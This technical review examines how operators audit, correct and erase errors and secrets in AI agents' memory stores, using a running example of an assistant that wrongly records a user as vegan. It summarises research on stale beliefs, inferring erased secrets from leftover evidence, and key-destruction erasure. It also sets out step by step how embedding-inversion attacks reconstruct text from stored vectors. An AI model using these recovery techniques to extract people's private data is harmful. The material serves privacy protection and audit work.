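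| 4. Ask unrelated questions that it used to answer correctly | "Find me somewhere quiet for lunch." | Still answers them correctly |
| 5. Repeat all of these after the next consolidation | The same requests | Still passes |

Each test needs a new session, because in the old one the agent can still read Ines's complaint in its context window. Each test also needs several runs. Even after ten passes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and lowering that limit to 5% takes 59.

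An agent can pass the first test for the wrong reason. For example, it would pass if the auditor had deleted E2 without restoring E1. Asking about the steakhouse would reveal the mistake, as would checking the list of retrieved entries, which should include E1 but not E2 or E3.

The third test is harder to score because Ines may want vegan food that day. The agent can book a vegan restaurant, but it should not agree that she always needs one. *PACMI* (2026), a method for invalidating outdated entries, scores such answers on whether they are correct, whether they use an outdated entry as if it were current, and whether they reject the false assumption. An agent that books the fish restaurant and adds "although you're vegan" gives a correct answer but still treats the outdated entry as current. The agent may still cite an old entry as history, for example to explain that it turned down the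 restaurant on 24 March because its memory listed Ines as vegan.

For the fourth test, the auditor should include questions on topics close to the repair, such as where Ines usually has lunch, because a repair can make correct answers wrong. The fifth test is necessary because consolidation also rewrites entries that nobody has complained about and can damage them, as Zhang and colleagues found in their puzzle experiment.

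The tests can also reintroduce the error. If the auditor types "Book a vegan place as usual" in Ines's account, the memory-writing model may record again that she is vegan. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) checks for a similar effect after deletions. A questioner tries to recover the deleted information, the system writes the recovered answer to memory, and a fresh session shows whether the agent uses it. The auditor can avoid this by testing on a copy of the memory.

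### How an old belief returns

Turn 14 is still on file because the auditor needs it as evidence. If the operator later rebuilds the memory from the conversations, perhaps for a new model, the model will read the order for the colleague and may make the same mistake. The conversations also contain the agent's own replies from March, in which it may have called Ines vegan. A rebuild should therefore include her correction of 24 March and give it priority over the earlier turns.

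Caches, which store results so that software can reuse them, are another source. Zhao and colleagues point out that cached outputs can remain visible after someone has changed or removed the data behind them. A shortlist of restaurants saved on 20 March could keep excluding fish restaurants even though E3 is in quarantine. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that save fixes for errors from outside services. When a service's data change, a saved fix can fail without warning. The paper's protocol attaches a version stamp to each fix so that the agent can discard it once it is out of date. Ines's shortlist could likewise carry the version number of the dietary entry it was based on.

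Another agent may also have a copy of the belief. Suppose Ines's travel assistant read her profile on 15 March and noted that she needs vegan meals on flights. Correcting the lunch assistant's memory doesn't change that note. If the two agents share a store, the travel assistant may later write the belief back with a new write time, and it will look like fresh evidence. The auditor should find out which other agents read E2 and correct their memories too.

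Even a single store can hold several copies of the same belief. *The Agent That Remembers What You Took Back*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of one preference stored as "vegetarian", "doesn't eat meat" and "ordered the veggie option twice". Correcting only one of these entries leaves the other two active. Searching for the belief in several wordings before closing the case reduces this risk.

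### Recognising a change and acting on it

An agent may know that an entry is out of date and still act on it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, measured this with 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one obsolete without explicitly contradicting it. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg playing basketball. The researchers placed each pair of messages in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation, mostly about other things, and asked three questions:

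- **Direct question.** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise.** Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Action.** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

A language model judged the 1,200 answers from each system and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the systems. The first three columns are averages over the test's two kinds of scenario.

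| System | Direct question | False premise | Action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem (memory system) | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 (memory system) | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem (the researchers' system) | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

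Qwen detected the change in 59% of cases but acted on it in only 31%. The false-premise question was the hardest for nearly every system. Scores were also lower when the change affected the old fact only indirectly, as a broken leg affects a commute. On direct questions, Gemini got 92% right when both messages were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, and 69% when they were not.

The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that scored 8.7% on its own, which partly explains their low results.

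LightMem's errors often began at the update stage. When a new message arrived, LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in use. Search was not the main problem, since LightMem retrieved the newer message for about three quarters of the direct and false-premise questions. Even then, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those with a false premise.

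CUPMem makes that decision when it writes to memory. A model chooses whether to keep, retire or replace each old entry that a new message might affect, or to mark its current value as unknown. The search for affected entries extends to related subjects, so a message about a health problem can lead the model to review an entry about a sports routine. When the agent answers, it treats only active entries as current. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better answers to the direct and false-premise questions. On the action questions, it still did much worse than Gemini without a memory system.

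Ines's agent has an easier task because the auditor has already removed the conflict. But asking it "Is Ines vegan?" would still be a poor substitute for asking it to book lunch, because it could answer correctly and then get the booking wrong.

### Correcting is not erasing

A corrected error may stay on file as long as the agent no longer uses it, but a secret has to be erased. Suppose that on 2 April the colleague learns that Ines's assistant has stored their diet and asks the operator to erase it, as European law allows in many cases. The operator has to make sure that nobody can recover the diet from what is left, even if the assistant no longer mentions it.

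Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *MEMCUT* that deleting the message that disclosed a secret is often not enough. They placed 456 invented secrets in 15 conversations about work, family and friends, which averaged 2,893 turns. Besides the turns that disclosed the secret, each conversation contained about eight that together implied it without stating it.

Let *D* be the turns that disclose a secret and *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub>, … the smallest sets of other turns from which a reader can infer it. Deleting a set of turns *X* erases the secret only if

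*D* ⊆ *X* and *X* ∩ *S*<sub>*i*</sub> ≠ ∅ for every *i*.

*X* must contain every disclosing turn and at least one turn from each of the other sets. A secret had about 16 such sets on average, but they overlapped, so deleting three well-chosen turns besides the disclosure was usually enough.

The researchers tested five memory designs with four models. They first asked each model about the secret using the system's own search, then gave the same model all the surviving material that came from the disclosure or the evidence. The ranges in the table cover all 20 combinations.

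| Deleted | Secret recovered through the system's own search | Secret recovered from surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The disclosure | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| The disclosure and the ten best matches for the deletion request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| The disclosure and ten turns that a model chose from the best 20 | 4–33% | 39–76% |

An operator who only questioned the assistant would greatly overestimate what had been erased. But the last column doesn't measure how easily an intruder would find a secret, because the researchers gave the model the relevant turns. They also designed the evidence, so the results don't show how often real conversations contain such evidence.

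The model could infer the secrets in four ways. It could combine facts about one thing, such as a code name, a site visit and an address that together identify a company's takeover target. It could add up values, such as payments that together reveal a debt. It could put events in order, such as an offer, a revision and a withdrawal that show what now applies. Or it could follow a chain from one person or firm to another.

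Secrets that could be inferred from a chain of facts were the hardest to erase. In one case, a user wanted the assistant to forget that their company had hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. The chain had four links: the firm's contract, its ownership, the marriage and the husband's position. Two turns supported each link, so the operator could break the chain by deleting both turns for any one link. But a search using the request's wording ranked the relevant turns from 3rd to 141st. The top 20 results included only two of them, from different links, and deleting both left the chain intact. When the model had 50 results to choose from, it deleted both turns about the marriage, which broke the chain.

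Looking at more candidates generally worked better than deleting more of them. On a subset of the secrets, choosing ten turns from 60 candidates instead of 20 lowered the recoverable share by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points, while deleting all 20 lowered it by at most 6.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest following names instead of wording to find the remaining evidence.

Information about the colleague's diet can remain in the same way. If the operator deletes turn 14 and E6, the agent's mailbox may still contain a receipt for a vegan lunch on 3 March, and its calendar may show who ate with Ines that day.

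### Erasing by destroying keys

Text can remain on disk after an operator deletes it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, read the code of Mem0 2.2.1 and found that deleting an entry writes its old text to a history table. In a trial with 60 messages, they searched for the topics to be forgotten and deleted all 20 matching entries, but six secrets were still in that table. Databases can also keep deleted rows in unused space, and backups made before the deletion still contain them.

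Derived entries add further copies. In one experiment, a small model wrote 967 derived entries from 2,795 turns. It copied 14 of the 35 planted secrets, such as door codes, word for word into at least one entry.

Their system, LinEra, encrypts every item and erases it by destroying the key. The key of an original message comes from a master secret. The key *k* of a derived entry *d* also depends on the keys of all its parents:

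*k*<sub>*d*</sub> = *H*( *k*<sub>1</sub>, …, *k*<sub>*m*</sub>, *F*(*M*, *d*) ),

where *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k*<sub>*m*</sub> are the parents' keys, *F*(*M*, *d*) is a value computed for this entry from the master secret *M*, and *H* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. Without one of the parents' keys, the software can't compute the entry's key.

LinEra arranges the master secret as a tree so that it can destroy one key without losing the others. The secret at the top produces two below it, each of those produces two more, and so on down to the individual values. Nobody can compute a secret from the ones below it. With eight messages, the software can destroy the third key by discarding the top secret and keeping only three lower ones, which reproduce the keys for messages 1–2, message 4 and messages 5–8.

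Destroying the key to turn 14 would make E2, E3 and E6 unreadable together, even in old backups, without the operator having to find them first.

Ameur and colleagues tested this on ten conversations in which they had planted 71 secrets. They assumed an attacker later obtained every file and all current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when the system destroyed only the forgotten message's own key, and none with LinEra.

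The guarantee depends on counting everything the model could read while writing an entry as a parent. When LinEra counted only the three most similar texts, the attacker could still learn the topic of 13 secrets. The broad rule also erases many harmless entries. If an entry descends from *f* turns and the operator forgets a random share *p* of all turns, the entry survives with probability of about

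(1 − *p*)<sup>*f*</sup>.

When *p* is 1%, an entry based on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 180 turns has a 16% chance. The number of turns the model reads at a time therefore strongly affects how many entries survive. The answer scores below measure, out of 100, how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer, and cover only questions whose evidence the operator did not erase.

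| | Whole sessions | Four turns at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns behind an entry | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived entries lost after forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score afterwards | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after the model rewrote lost entries | 27.9 | 31.8 |

In this test, the safer method of writing from a few turns at a time gave better answers even before any erasure. However, it needs more model calls, and the test used small writing models, with at most seven billion parameters. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages by default. In the 60-message trial, the broad rule therefore left only 3 of 130 entries, which the model would have had to replace.

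Ines would lose E5, the entry about her regular lunch place, if the agent had read E3 when writing it. Her remark about Green Table would survive, so the agent could use that remark to write E5 again.

Destroying keys does not solve the problem that *MEMCUT* measures. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover information that other messages also contain. The lunch receipt has its own key, so destroying another message's key leaves it readable. The guarantee also doesn't cover copies made outside the system before the request, or what the model's weights already contain.

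### What the model itself remembers

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, studied models trained to look up facts in a database instead of storing them in their weights. They measured how much deleted information remained in the weights by asking each question with the database intact, after deleting the fact, and after deleting it with the database search switched off. Any correct answer in the last condition must come from the weights or from a lucky guess.

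In 12,228 such tests, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time with the search off. With the search on, it did so in 0.7% of tests on the database published with the model and in up to 13.6% on small databases the researchers built to make deletion difficult. So almost all the deleted answers that the model still gave came through retrieval. In one case, the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, but the database still listed Washington, D.C. as the seat of its government. The model found that entry and gave the deleted answer.

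Rephrasing the question made little difference. Across six wordings, the model still gave the deleted answer in 6.1% to 9.9% of tests. For this model, the entries left in the database mattered much more than how the question was worded.

The model had only 382 million parameters, and its training was designed to keep facts out of its weights. An ordinary model could probably still name the capital of the United States. But a private fact such as the colleague's diet is unlikely to be in a model's weights unless someone trained it on the conversations. An operator can check this with the same comparison. If the assistant can name the diet only when its memory is on, the information is still somewhere in the store.

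### Keeping history and removing it

The colleague's request conflicts with the audit, which needs turn 14 and the history of E2 as evidence. Marking false entries as invalid instead of deleting them, as tianpan.co recommends, works for corrections but leaves any secret they contain readable.

Ding and colleagues describe a direct conflict between unalterable histories and the right to erasure, because a log that blocks every change also blocks requested deletions. Many memory systems leave this conflict unresolved. According to *Agentic Unlearning* (2026), Mem0 relies on the application to keep deletions and audit records consistent.

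One solution is to keep the record of an event separate from its content. The log in MemLineage, the system by Ouyang and Hou, holds only a hash of each entry's identifier and signature, so an operator could erase the text and leave the log intact. MemLineage deliberately does not destroy content, so erasing the text would be an additional step. A plain hash of the text itself would not protect a short, predictable sentence, because anyone can compute the hash of "Ines is vegan" and compare it with the stored one.

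Another solution is to destroy the encryption keys and leave the history in place. This also works on backups that the operator can't edit, but LinEra leaves the links between entries readable. Someone who obtained the files could still see that an erased message had led to three other entries, and when the system wrote them.

Ordinary deletion can also follow the links between entries, as repairs do. Ding and colleagues warn of missing links and of loops, which agents can create when they pass work to one another. *Agentic Unlearning* adds that deleting every derived entry may destroy material that other entries or users still need.

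To remove the colleague's diet from the record, the operator has to erase more than turn 14 and E6. The history still contains E2's text, "Ines is vegan", and the auditor's note that turn 14 describes her colleague's diet, which together reveal that the colleague is vegan. The operator can erase the text of E2 and E3 and shorten the note to "E2 withdrawn on 24 March because it described the wrong person; source erased on request on 2 April". The agent's logged reason for the refusal may also contain the word "vegan", so the operator has to check that too. An auditor can then still establish that a wrong entry was in use from 3 to 24 March, but can no longer check what it said or whether the correction was right.

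## Whether plain text is easier to repair than embeddings

Ines's auditor has relied throughout on being able to read the memory. Anyone who knows Ines can see that "Ines is vegan" is wrong, but nobody could spot the mistake by looking at an embedding of the same sentence, which may be a list of 1,536 numbers. The strongest argument for plain text is that a person can inspect it without special tools, correct it in any editor, and compare the old and new versions line by line. Lacasse and colleagues, who built the MOSS system, add that the closeness of two embeddings explains nothing a human can verify, and that an index of embeddings is tied to the model that produced it.

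Editing an agent's text memory can directly change what the agent does. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a virtual body on a simulated island, with some blocks, a rock and no task, and let them keep notes in text files for thirty hours. The researchers reset the context window every hour, so only the files carried over what the agents had learned. One agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers erased every mention of this, the agent built significantly taller towers in a one-hour test. They also erased a true entry from another agent's files, which explained how to make extra blocks by throwing the rock. That agent then built an average of two five-block towers instead of six, and its scores on three other tasks did not change.

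These edits worked well partly because the researchers already knew which belief to remove. They edited the memories of three selected agents and tested no other kind of store, so the experiment shows that people can repair a text memory, but it doesn't show that other kinds are harder to repair. The agents rarely deleted anything they had written, although they could read all of it.

### What an embedding store contains

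Most memory systems that use embeddings, such as Mem0 and A-MEM, also keep the text, so an auditor can read the store much like any other database. OpenClaw likewise combines text files with embedding search.

A store is opaque if it keeps the vectors and discards the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) mentions organisations that may do this to hold less personal data. Memory inside a model is opaque too, whether it is in the weights or in internal states that software saves and reloads.

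A vector cannot sensibly be edited by hand. An embedding model computes a vector *v* = *f*(*t*) from a text *t*, and a search typically compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

No single number in *v* stands for Ines or her diet. If all 1,536 numbers have the same magnitude and the auditor sets one to zero, the cosine between the old and new vectors is √(1 − 1/1536) ≈ 0.9997, so search results would hardly change. Changing many numbers would move the vector further, but the auditor couldn't tell what the new position meant, and it might not correspond to any sentence. The practical method is to write the correct text and compute *f* again. This takes one call to the embedding model, but somebody has to know what the entry should say.

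### Recovering text from a vector

If only the vector is left, an auditor can try to reconstruct the text, a process called embedding inversion. The best-known method, Vec2Text, works by repeated guessing:

1. A trained model, the inverter, turns the vector into a first guess at the text.
2. The software computes the embedding of the guess.
3. A second model, the corrector, compares this embedding with the original one and rewrites the guess.
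4. The software repeats the last two steps until the embeddings stop getting closer or it reaches a set limit.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced a method for recovering text from embeddings and reported that it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and obtained mostly similar scores after one round of correction.

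Elaasar and Lopes trained the same kind of attack on two commercial embedding models, from OpenAI and Mistral, and on an older open model, GTR-base. They used 800 texts per category, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed at most five corrections. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | GTR-base | Mistral | OpenAI |
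|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates don't show that newer embeddings reveal less than those of 2023, because the texts and search settings differed. The high rate for health may come partly from stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a model could guess without much help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well their models would guess without a vector.

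The reconstructions of ordinary prose were usually close to the original in meaning even when inexact, but that may not be good enough for an audit. "Agnes is vegan" would be very similar to "Ines is vegan" but about the wrong person, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names, numbers or sensitive details were reconstructed correctly. The attack also requires lengthy training, which took about 62 hours on five graphics processors for OpenAI's model.

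An auditor who already suspects that an entry encodes a particular sentence, such as "Ines is vegan", can use an easier test. They can embed that sentence with the same model and compare the result with the stored vector. A cosine similarity of almost 1 would be good evidence that the entry encoded this sentence or something very close to it. The test needs the original embedding model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

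Erasure is incomplete if even part of the text can be recovered. If the operator deletes the text about the colleague's diet but leaves its embeddings, someone may be able to reconstruct the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* therefore recommends protecting embeddings in the same way as text.

### Corrected text with an old vector

In a store that keeps both text and embeddings, a correction can change an entry's text but leave its embedding out of date. Suppose the auditor changes E2's text from "Ines is vegan" to "Ines eats fish but no meat", but the software doesn't compute a new embedding. When Ines asks for a seafood restaurant, the search compares her request with the embedding of the old sentence, so the entry may rank too low for the agent to retrieve it. When she asks for a vegan café, the search is more likely to return the entry, even though its text is now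 about fish. The auditor can't detect this fault by reading the record, because the text is correct.

Some indexes also hold their own copy of the text. Editing the main record then leaves "Ines is vegan" in the index, and the agent may keep reading it.

*MRMS* (Li and Shi-Nash, 2026) describes outdated embeddings that remain retrievable after a correction as a common failure in agent memory. The MRMS system stores each entry as a structured record, a vector and a node in a graph. The record is authoritative, while the vector is used only to find the entry and must lead to exactly one record. Before the agent can use a retrieved entry, the software checks the record to see whether the entry is still active. If the vectors are damaged or the operator changes the embedding model, the software can recompute them from the records.

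Li and Shi-Nash tested the parts of this design on 800 tasks generated by a program, 100 of each of eight kinds. The table shows how often each version selected the right entries in four of those kinds.

| Version | Fact revised | No valid entry left | Entries contradict each other | Supporting evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search only | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With filters for person, task and source | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
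| With rules for status and time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With the graph as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The contrast is so sharp because the test contained the information each added part needed. The vector-only version ignored the status of entries by design, and the test used no language model. The result supports checking the record before using a search result, but it doesn't measure how often real systems return outdated entries.

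The rule also depends on the record being right. From 3 to 24 March, Ines's memory listed E2 as active and E1 as superseded. MRMS would have enforced both labels and kept the correct entry from the agent. The rule becomes useful on 24 March, when the auditor withdraws E2, because any vector left over from E2 then loses its effect. Software can find vectors that no longer match an edited text by saving the text's version number with each vector and listing the vectors that have an older number than the current text.

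### Ines's memory in git

Text files have no vectors to keep up to date unless someone adds a search index. They do need a history, which programmers usually keep with git, a version-control program. Git saves snapshots of the files as commits, each with an identifier, an author, a time and a message.

Suppose Ines's assistant keeps its memory in a file called `ines.md`, with one entry per line, and its software makes a commit after every write. When a new entry supersedes an old one, the agent replaces the line. On 24 March the file looks like this:

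```
Ines is vegan.
Ines likes quiet places.
Choose only vegan restaurants for Ines.
Ines's regular lunch place is Green Table.
```

The auditor can investigate and correct the first line with four commands. The identifier `7c1e9a2` stands for the commit of 3 March.

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `git log -S "Ines is vegan" -- ines.md` | Lists the commits that added or removed this sentence, here only the one of 3 March |
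| `git blame ines.md` | Shows the last commit that changed each line: 3 March for the first line, 10 March for the third |
| `git diff 7c1e9a2~1 7c1e9a2 -- ines.md` | Shows what changed on 3 March |
| `git revert 7c1e9a2` | Makes a new commit that reverses that change |

The third command prints these two lines, among others:

```
-Ines eats fish but no meat.
+Ines is vegan.
```

The auditor sees at once that the new entry replaced a correct one. The revert restores the correct line and removes the false one, while the history still shows what the file contained in between. If the auditor didn't know which words to search for, they could use `git bisect` to run the halving search described earlier.

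The revert leaves the third line, the rule about vegan restaurants, in place. Git compares lines of text and has no record that the model derived the rule from the entry above it. If the auditor tries to revert the commit of 10 March, git stops and reports a conflict, because the assistant has since added the line about Green Table directly below the rule. The auditor has to resolve the conflict by hand, deleting the rule and keeping the line about Green Table.

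### Where version control falls short

With Git, the auditor can trace the entry to a commit of 3 March at 12:06, but can trace it to turn 14 only if the software recorded the source turn in the commit message or next to the entry. Git's dates also show only when an entry was written, not when the fact was true.

Rewriting a whole file makes its history harder to use. Suppose the consolidation of 10 March had turned the whole file into a paragraph: "Ines follows a vegan diet, likes quiet places and should be taken only to vegan restaurants." `git blame` would date this text to 10 March, and a search for the new wording would find the same commit. The auditor would have to open the previous version and search again using its wording. An agent that rewrites its notes every night adds another such step each time, and the repeated rewriting also damages the content.

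The paragraph also mixes three statements in one line, so reverting the commit would undo all of them. The auditor would have to edit the sentence by hand and might overlook the clause about restaurants. Putting each entry on its own line makes a file easier to repair, though duller to read.

Readable text loses much of its advantage when the archive is large. Lacasse and colleagues' MOSS covers about 44 million tokens of one scholar's conversations. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 2,200 hours, more than a working year. Auditing an archive of that size depends on a search index, however readable the files are.

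Finally, git makes erasure harder. A revert removes a sentence from the current file but keeps it in the history. Each commit's identifier depends on its content and on the commits before it, so removing the colleague's diet from the March commit would change the identifier of every later commit. Anyone who had copied the repository would still have the old history.

### GitOfThoughts: audit features, cost and accuracy

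Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026), in *GitOfThoughts*, used git as the working memory of an agent that solves problems. Every step of reasoning that the agent scores becomes a commit, with the score attached as a note and the outcome as a label. The agent finds old lessons by searching the git history. An investigator can restore the state at any step, or compare line by line the reasoning in a successful attempt with that in a failed one. Shekar and colleagues used the same tools to check their own experiment and confirmed that none of the commits contained the expected answers.

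The design can also reveal contradictions when two agents combine their memories. The researchers put five contradictory lessons into two copies of a memory and merged them. Git reported all five as conflicts, while joining the files kept all five contradictions without warning. Git detects a contradiction only if both agents write about the topic in the same file. When the software named each file after a fingerprint of its content, contradictory lessons went into different files and the merge reported nothing. The lessons were placeholders, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how often agents would put real lessons about a topic in the same file.

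Shekar and colleagues compared git with three other stores. The costs in the table come from a memory of 40 short lessons. The accuracy figures come from a separate experiment, in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted 500 math problems with access to 2,000 other problems and their solutions.

| Store | Write | Read | Size | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | – | 66.6% |
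| Markdown file | 0.51 ms | 0.00 ms | 69 KB | 66.8% |
| Graph | 0.14 ms | 0.35 ms | 184 KB | – |
| Git | 15.4 ms | 48.0 ms | 191 KB | 65.8% |
| Embeddings | 30.4 ms | 20.3 ms | 656 KB | 68.2% |

The embedding store took about 60 times as long to write an entry as the plain file and needed almost ten times the space. Both write times are still short compared with a call to a large model. The memory held only 40 lessons, so these results are weak evidence about large stores, where reading a whole file becomes slow and fills the model's context window.

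None of the stores improved accuracy by more than chance could explain. In an earlier trial with 40 science questions, git scored 15 percentage points higher than no memory, but the lead shrank to 1 point when the researchers repeated the test with 98 questions. Having the model answer five times and taking the most common answer did raise the score on the mathematics problems, to 70.0%.

Memory helped only when it contained a copy or a paraphrase of the problem. The small model then gained 12 to 13.5 points, and a larger one gained 22.5 to 28.5. Neither gained anything from a stored problem that needed the same method but had different numbers.

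Shekar and colleagues conclude that git provides its audit features without reducing accuracy. The data are consistent with that, but the 95% interval for git extends down to a loss of about four points. The result doesn't apply to an assistant like Ines's, because a model can try to solve a mathematics problem without memory but can't work out what Ines eats. For questions about past conversations, the way memories are stored and searched can matter a great deal.

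### Notes that link to unchangeable sources

One way to supply what git lacks is to put the source next to each statement. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, built a system called SOMEM, in which the agent writes Markdown documents about topics and may reorganise them freely. The original messages are stored separately, and neither the agent nor its edits may change them. Each statement has a footnote with the time of the event and the messages that support it. In simplified form, E2 would look like this:

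```
Ines is vegan.[^e2]

[^e2]: Time: 3 March; Sources: conversation of 3 March, turn 14
```

With the footnote, the auditor can go from the sentence to the order for the colleague in one step. The footnote is attached to the statement, not the file, so it can also survive a reorganisation that would make `git blame` unreliable.

SOMEM checks every edit and rejects any that alters a source, points to a message that doesn't exist or breaks a link between paragraphs. After each accepted edit, a program uses the documents to rebuild a timeline, a list of recent entries and a graph of links, so a correction reaches all three without a model rewriting them.

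Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cover structure, not truth. E2 would pass because turn 14 exists and the link to it works. The agent also maintains Core, a short document of lasting preferences and standing requirements that it reads before every question. Core might include a rule like "Choose only vegan restaurants for Ines." The program doesn't derive Core from the other documents, so the auditor would have to check it separately.

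Fu and colleagues tested SOMEM on the 1,540 LoCoMo questions, using GPT-6 Luna both to write the memory and to answer them. They then removed parts of the finished memory and asked the questions again.

| What the agent could read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything | 89.0% |
| Everything except the original messages | 80.3% |
| Only the original messages | 86.0% |

The agent lost more accuracy without the messages than without its own notes. The loss was largest on questions that needed a single fact, where accuracy fell from 94.5% to 83.4%. Keeping the sources therefore helps the agent as well as the auditor. But the memory had been built with all its parts in place, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

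In the same test, Mem0 answered 80.3% correctly and A-MEM 60.1%. The systems also differ in what they extract and how they search, so these scores don't show that documents are better than embeddings. SOMEM itself lets the agent choose between keyword search and embedding search.

### Records that a program can query

A program can search structured records by their fields. In MOSS, a model decides what to look for, and software turns this into a SQL database query. No model is involved in running the query, so the same query on the same data always returns the same result. The system logs every query, so an auditor can repeat the search behind a wrong answer and see whether the agent used a bad query or the index contained a bad entry. For an old answer, the auditor also needs a copy of the database as it was at the time.

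This reproducibility covers only the search. The model may phrase the same request differently the next day, and models also wrote the summaries and topic labels that the queries use. If a summary states that Ines is vegan, the query will reliably return that statement, whether or not she is. A system based on embeddings can also log the vector of a request and repeat an exact search over the same index to get the same ranking, but it can't give a readable reason why two texts count as similar. Lacasse and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say they know of no such system that can show what it retrieved, by which query and why.

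The evidence for MOSS comes from about a year of daily use by one of its designers. Lacasse and colleagues have not yet compared MOSS with a vector store under controlled conditions, though they plan to.

Records are most useful for derived entries, provided that they include the parents of each one. If Ines's assistant kept these in a table, the auditor could find everything made directly from E2 with one line:

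```
SELECT child FROM parents WHERE parent = 'E2';
```

The answer is E3, and repeating the search from there finds E5. A database without such a table can't be searched this way. MOSS has about five million links between pieces of conversation, but they connect pieces that are close in time, theme or mood, for example, and don't record which entry a summary came from.

### The three kinds of store compared

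| Task | Text files in git | Text with embeddings | Structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the memory | In any editor | In a database viewer or an export | With a query or a viewer |
| Find an entry | By its words, so paraphrases are easy to miss | By its meaning, with some false matches | By its fields, if they are filled in correctly |
| Date it | From the commits | From saved versions, if there are any | From one or both clocks, depending on the design |
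| Find its source turn | Only if the software recorded it | Only if the software recorded it | Only if the software recorded it |
| Edit it | Change the line | Change the text and recompute the vector | Change the fields and any copies in an index |
| Repair derived entries | Search for related words | Search for related meanings | Follow the list of parents, if there is one |
| Undo a change | Revert the commit and resolve any conflicts | Restore an earlier version and its vector | Restore the earlier row |

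For a memory as small as Ines's, the text file is the easiest to repair, because its owner can read all of it and git dates each change and can undo it. As the store grows, the owner has to rely more on search, which favours embeddings because they can also find paraphrases. Records with parent links are better than either for long chains of derived entries, because a program can follow the links without guessing from the wording.

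Software could also combine these forms by keeping entries as lines of text, saving their sources and parents in a table, and computing embeddings from the text whenever it changes. The embeddings would be a disposable index, as in MRMS, and a person could still read and edit every entry.

According to their makers' documentation, several current agents keep their memory in files, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and agents that use Anthropic's memory tool. With Anthropic's tool, the developer has to add git or another version history to be able to undo an edit. Cloos and colleagues also ran agents on OpenAI's Codex and Kimi Code with text files as memory, but they added those files themselves, so their setup doesn't show how either product stores memory by default.

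### An experiment that would decide the question

Shekar and colleagues compared stores by cost and accuracy, Fu and colleagues compared complete systems by their answers, and Li and Shi-Nash compared versions of one design on generated records. None of them measured how long it takes to repair a wrong entry in each kind of store, or how often the repair succeeds.

A controlled experiment would store the same entries in text files under git, a store with text and embeddings, and a database of structured records. The researchers would plant errors, including a fact about the wrong person, an outdated fact, a fact missing a condition, and a rule derived from a false entry. Each auditor would receive only a user's complaint, such as Ines's about the fish restaurant, and would have to find the entry and its source turn, correct the entry, and repair anything derived from it. Some auditors should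 be people and others language models, because a format that suits one may not suit the other.

The most important control is for provenance. If only the database recorded source turns, it might perform better for that reason alone. Half of the trials in each store should therefore include source turns and parent links, and half should omit them. The experiment should also use small and large memories, perhaps 100 and 10,000 entries, because the advantage of readable text probably shrinks as the store grows.

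The researchers would record how long each repair took, whether the auditor found the right turn, how many derived entries remained wrong and how many correct entries the repair damaged. They would then repeat the failed request after the next consolidation to see whether the error had returned. They would need about 290 repairs in each of the two conditions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%.
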